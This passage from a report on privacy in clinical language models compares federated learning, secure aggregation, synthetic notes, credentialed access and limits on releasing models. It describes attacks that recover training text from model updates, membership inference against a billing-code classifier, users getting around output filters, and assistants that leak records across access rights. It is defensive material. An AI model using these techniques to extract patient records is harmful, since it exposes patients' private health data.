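Some simpler measures reduce memorisation but don't guarantee privacy. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend repeating records less often during training and considering their order, because models seem to memorise early examples less than later ones. A company could therefore train on its most sensitive notes first.

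### Federated learning

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model while each keeps its own records. The four-country study of patients coming off ventilators used this approach. A typical round has four steps:

1. A coordinator sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients.
3. Each hospital sends back the changed parameters, or the changes alone.
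4. The coordinator averages them, usually giving larger hospitals more weight, and starts the next round.

If a hospital with 8,000 patients returns a value of 0.40 for one parameter and a hospital with 2,000 returns 0.60, the new value is

(8,000 × 0.40 + 2,000 × 0.60) / 10,000 = 0.44

Each hospital keeps its own files, so there is no central archive to steal, but the updates can still reveal patient data. A language model stores a row of numbers for each word or part of a word, and training on a note changes the rows for the words in that note most. Someone who compares the model before and after training can therefore work out many of those words. Aroua and colleagues describe an attack called TAG that recovered words and whole sentences from updates, and report that a single update can expose a substantial part of the training text. A dishonest coordinator can also alter the model before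 sending it to the hospitals so that their updates reveal more.

Hospitals can hide their individual updates with secure aggregation. In a simple version with two hospitals, one adds a secret random number to its update and the other subtracts the same number. The coordinator sees two meaningless values, but their sum is correct. The hospitals can also add noise before they share anything. *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging* argues that most such systems treat all images alike, and so add too much noise to harmless images and too little to revealing ones.

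Even if nobody can read the updates, the finished model has still learned from every hospital's patients. Knolle and colleagues therefore state that federated learning provides no protection against their attacks. Differential privacy would instead protect the finished model by adding enough noise during training.

Federated learning can also reduce accuracy, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping, and a model built from the average of their updates may not work well for any of them. Adding noise reduces accuracy further. In one federated brain-scan study in Mohammadi's review, accuracy was 88% without noise and 78% at ε = 5.6. Federated learning would not help the company with notes from a single hospital.

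### Synthetic notes and records

A hospital might try to avoid these problems by publishing synthetic data, meaning artificial records that resemble the real ones. The more closely each artificial record follows a real one, the less this protects patients.

In *De-identification is not enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III to assign the 50 most common billing codes. They then used its predictions to guess which notes it had been trained on. With the full training set, this attack had an AUROC of 0.79. At its best setting, the share of training notes it flagged was 47 percentage points higher than the share of other notes. Removing names did not prevent this, because the classifier had learned from the medical content.

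They made synthetic notes by extracting up to 1,000 key phrases from each real note and asking GPT-3.5 to describe a patient using those phrases in the same order. To save money, they did this for only half of the training notes, so a fair comparison is with a classifier trained on the same half of the real notes. The last column gives the F1 score, which combines the share of assigned codes that were right with the share of correct codes that the classifier found.

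| Training data | Notes | Attack AUROC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes, full set | 8,066 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Real notes, half the set | 4,033 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Synthetic notes based on that half | 4,033 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.66–0.68 |

Using synthetic notes weakened the attack only slightly and made the classifier slightly worse at its task. Cutting the number of key phrases from 1,000 to 250 lowered the attack's AUROC by a further 0.02. The leak is to be expected, because each synthetic note describes one real patient's combination of diagnoses and treatments in new words.

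The figures probably overstate what an outsider could do. To estimate the worst case, Sarkar and colleagues trained the attack on the classifier's own predictions for notes they already knew were or weren't in its training set. The attacker also needs the patient's real note, so a successful attack reveals only that the note was in the training set.

A safer method is to train the generator with differential privacy. The hospital can then produce as many records as it likes without weakening the guarantee, because processing a private result cannot reveal more about the original data. But the noise this training adds makes the records less useful. Mohammadi and colleagues list one study of synthetic health records in which the AUROC was 0.80 without noise, 0.68 at ε = 10 and 0.66 at ε = 1. In another, which generated moving images of the heart, a score for the distance between generated and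 real images rose from 15.4 to 26.8 at ε = 10 and 29.8 at ε = 1.

Without such a guarantee, a generator can memorise patient data, as any other model can. Generated dialogue also tends to be too uniform. Synthetic records are most useful for writing and checking software before a team gets access to the real data, because mistakes in the records do little harm at that stage. Final training and testing should use real patient data where the law allows it.

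### Controlled access to the data

Restricting who can see the records does not reduce accuracy, because the data stay intact. PhysioNet (2026) labels its datasets open, restricted or credentialed, and MIMIC-IV is credentialed. Applicants must submit the report from a training course on research with human subjects, name a reference who will reply to PhysioNet, and then sign an agreement for the dataset.

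Under PhysioNet's agreement, users promise to keep the data secure, to use them only for scientific research, and not to share access or try to identify anyone. If they find something that might identify a patient, they must report where it is. Anyone who openly publishes results must also contribute the code. These duties continue after the agreement ends.

Many researchers would like to send the notes to a commercial language model. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) explains that the agreement forbids sharing the data with third parties, including through online platforms or an API (a connection through which one program uses another). It strongly recommends running a language model on the researcher's own computers. Somewhat inconsistently, it also tells people who use cloud services to check that the provider does not retain the data,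 train on them or let staff read them. Even a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because the provider may still log or cache the text. PhysioNet cannot verify any provider's practices and leaves the responsibility with the researcher.

These rules depend on users keeping their promises, because PhysioNet cannot see what happens to a downloaded copy. A secure research environment gives the data holder more control, because staff must approve anything researchers want to take out. The Foresight team used such an environment, and the European Health Data Space will require them.

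Staff of a secure research environment can check a results table for small counts that might identify someone, but they cannot find memorised notes by reading through billions of model parameters. They would have to test the model for leaks, release only its results, or keep it inside the environment. Researchers are also limited to the computing power and software the environment provides, which may restrict the size of the models they can train.

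Hardware can prevent a cloud provider's administrators from reading patient records. Aroua and colleagues describe trusted execution environments, in which a processor decrypts data only while working on them. This protection does not change what the model reveals in its answers.

### Limits on using or downloading a model

A data holder can apply similar rules to the trained model, as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did in March 2025 for controlled human genomic data. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies a generative model trained on such data, including its parameters, as derived from the data. Researchers may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and may not keep it after the project closes. NIH called this a temporary pause and asked for comments on how to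 protect the data.

In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy on controlled access. According to CITI Program, a research training provider, the draft would allow open sharing of personal health data only if the law required it, or if the patients' consent allowed it and the institution judged the risk very low. AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, asked NIH to also cover federated analysis and secure environments.

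Some developers already check people before letting them download a model. On Hugging Face, one model under a Stanford health-data licence is available only to people who accept the licence and prove they have completed the kind of course PhysioNet requires. This deters casual misuse, but the developer cannot monitor what an approved person does with the file.

If users can only send questions to a model, the developer can limit the number of queries, log them and look for suspicious patterns. These measures help against someone who generates thousands of passages in search of memorised text, but much less against membership inference, because the attack that Knolle and colleagues studied needs only one query about the patient. Withholding exact probabilities would make that attack harder, and Sarkar and colleagues advise against giving full access to them when membership in the training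 data is sensitive.

Output filters can block names and telephone numbers, but Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that the memorised text stays in the model and that persistent users may get around the filter. They recommend filters only as an addition to other controls.

A model can also reveal records it never trained on. Many hospital assistants search patients' files and add relevant passages to the question before the model answers. If the search isn't restricted by the user's access rights, a receptionist could get a summary of a psychiatric note. Aroua and colleagues also describe shared assistants that carry details from one conversation into another. Adding noise during training prevents neither problem. The hospital has to apply its usual access rules to every search and clear the assistant's memory between patients.

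### Combinations for three kinds of release

Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest basing safeguards on how much a user must already know about a patient to cause a leak, and on how sensitive the leaked information is. If a general prompt can produce a patient's details, the model needs broader testing and tighter access than if the user must first enter most of the patient's chart. The table applies this to the company's note-writing model.

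| Release | Training | Access | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one hospital | De-identified notes with copied text removed; noise if it does not harm small groups | Staff who may already open the patient's chart, with a log of queries | Another patient's details appear in a draft and the doctor misses them |
| Public interface | De-identified notes, and noise with a guarantee for each patient | User accounts, query limits, no exact probabilities, filters for names | Someone tests whether a known patient was in the data |
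| Downloadable weights | The strongest guarantee for each patient that still leaves the model useful, or synthetic notes from a generator with such a guarantee | Identity check, training certificate and signed licence | Nobody can limit queries or recall copies |

Most users inside the hospital already have access to patient records, so the model adds little exposure, and privacy protections that greatly reduce its accuracy would be hard to justify. The hospital should still remove identifiers before fine-tuning, so that the model inserts fewer names into the wrong patients' charts.

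A public interface lets people with no right to see any patient record use the same model. If adding noise to protect privacy makes the model's notes too inaccurate, the company should keep the model inside hospitals, because account checks and filters alone would not stop a membership attack.

Downloadable weights (the model's parameters) carry the most risk, because anyone who has the file can query it without limit, fine-tune it and pass it on. If someone later finds a leak, the company can shut down an interface but cannot delete downloaded copies. It should therefore release the model inside the hospital first, and widen access only after the model passes leak tests for the wider release.
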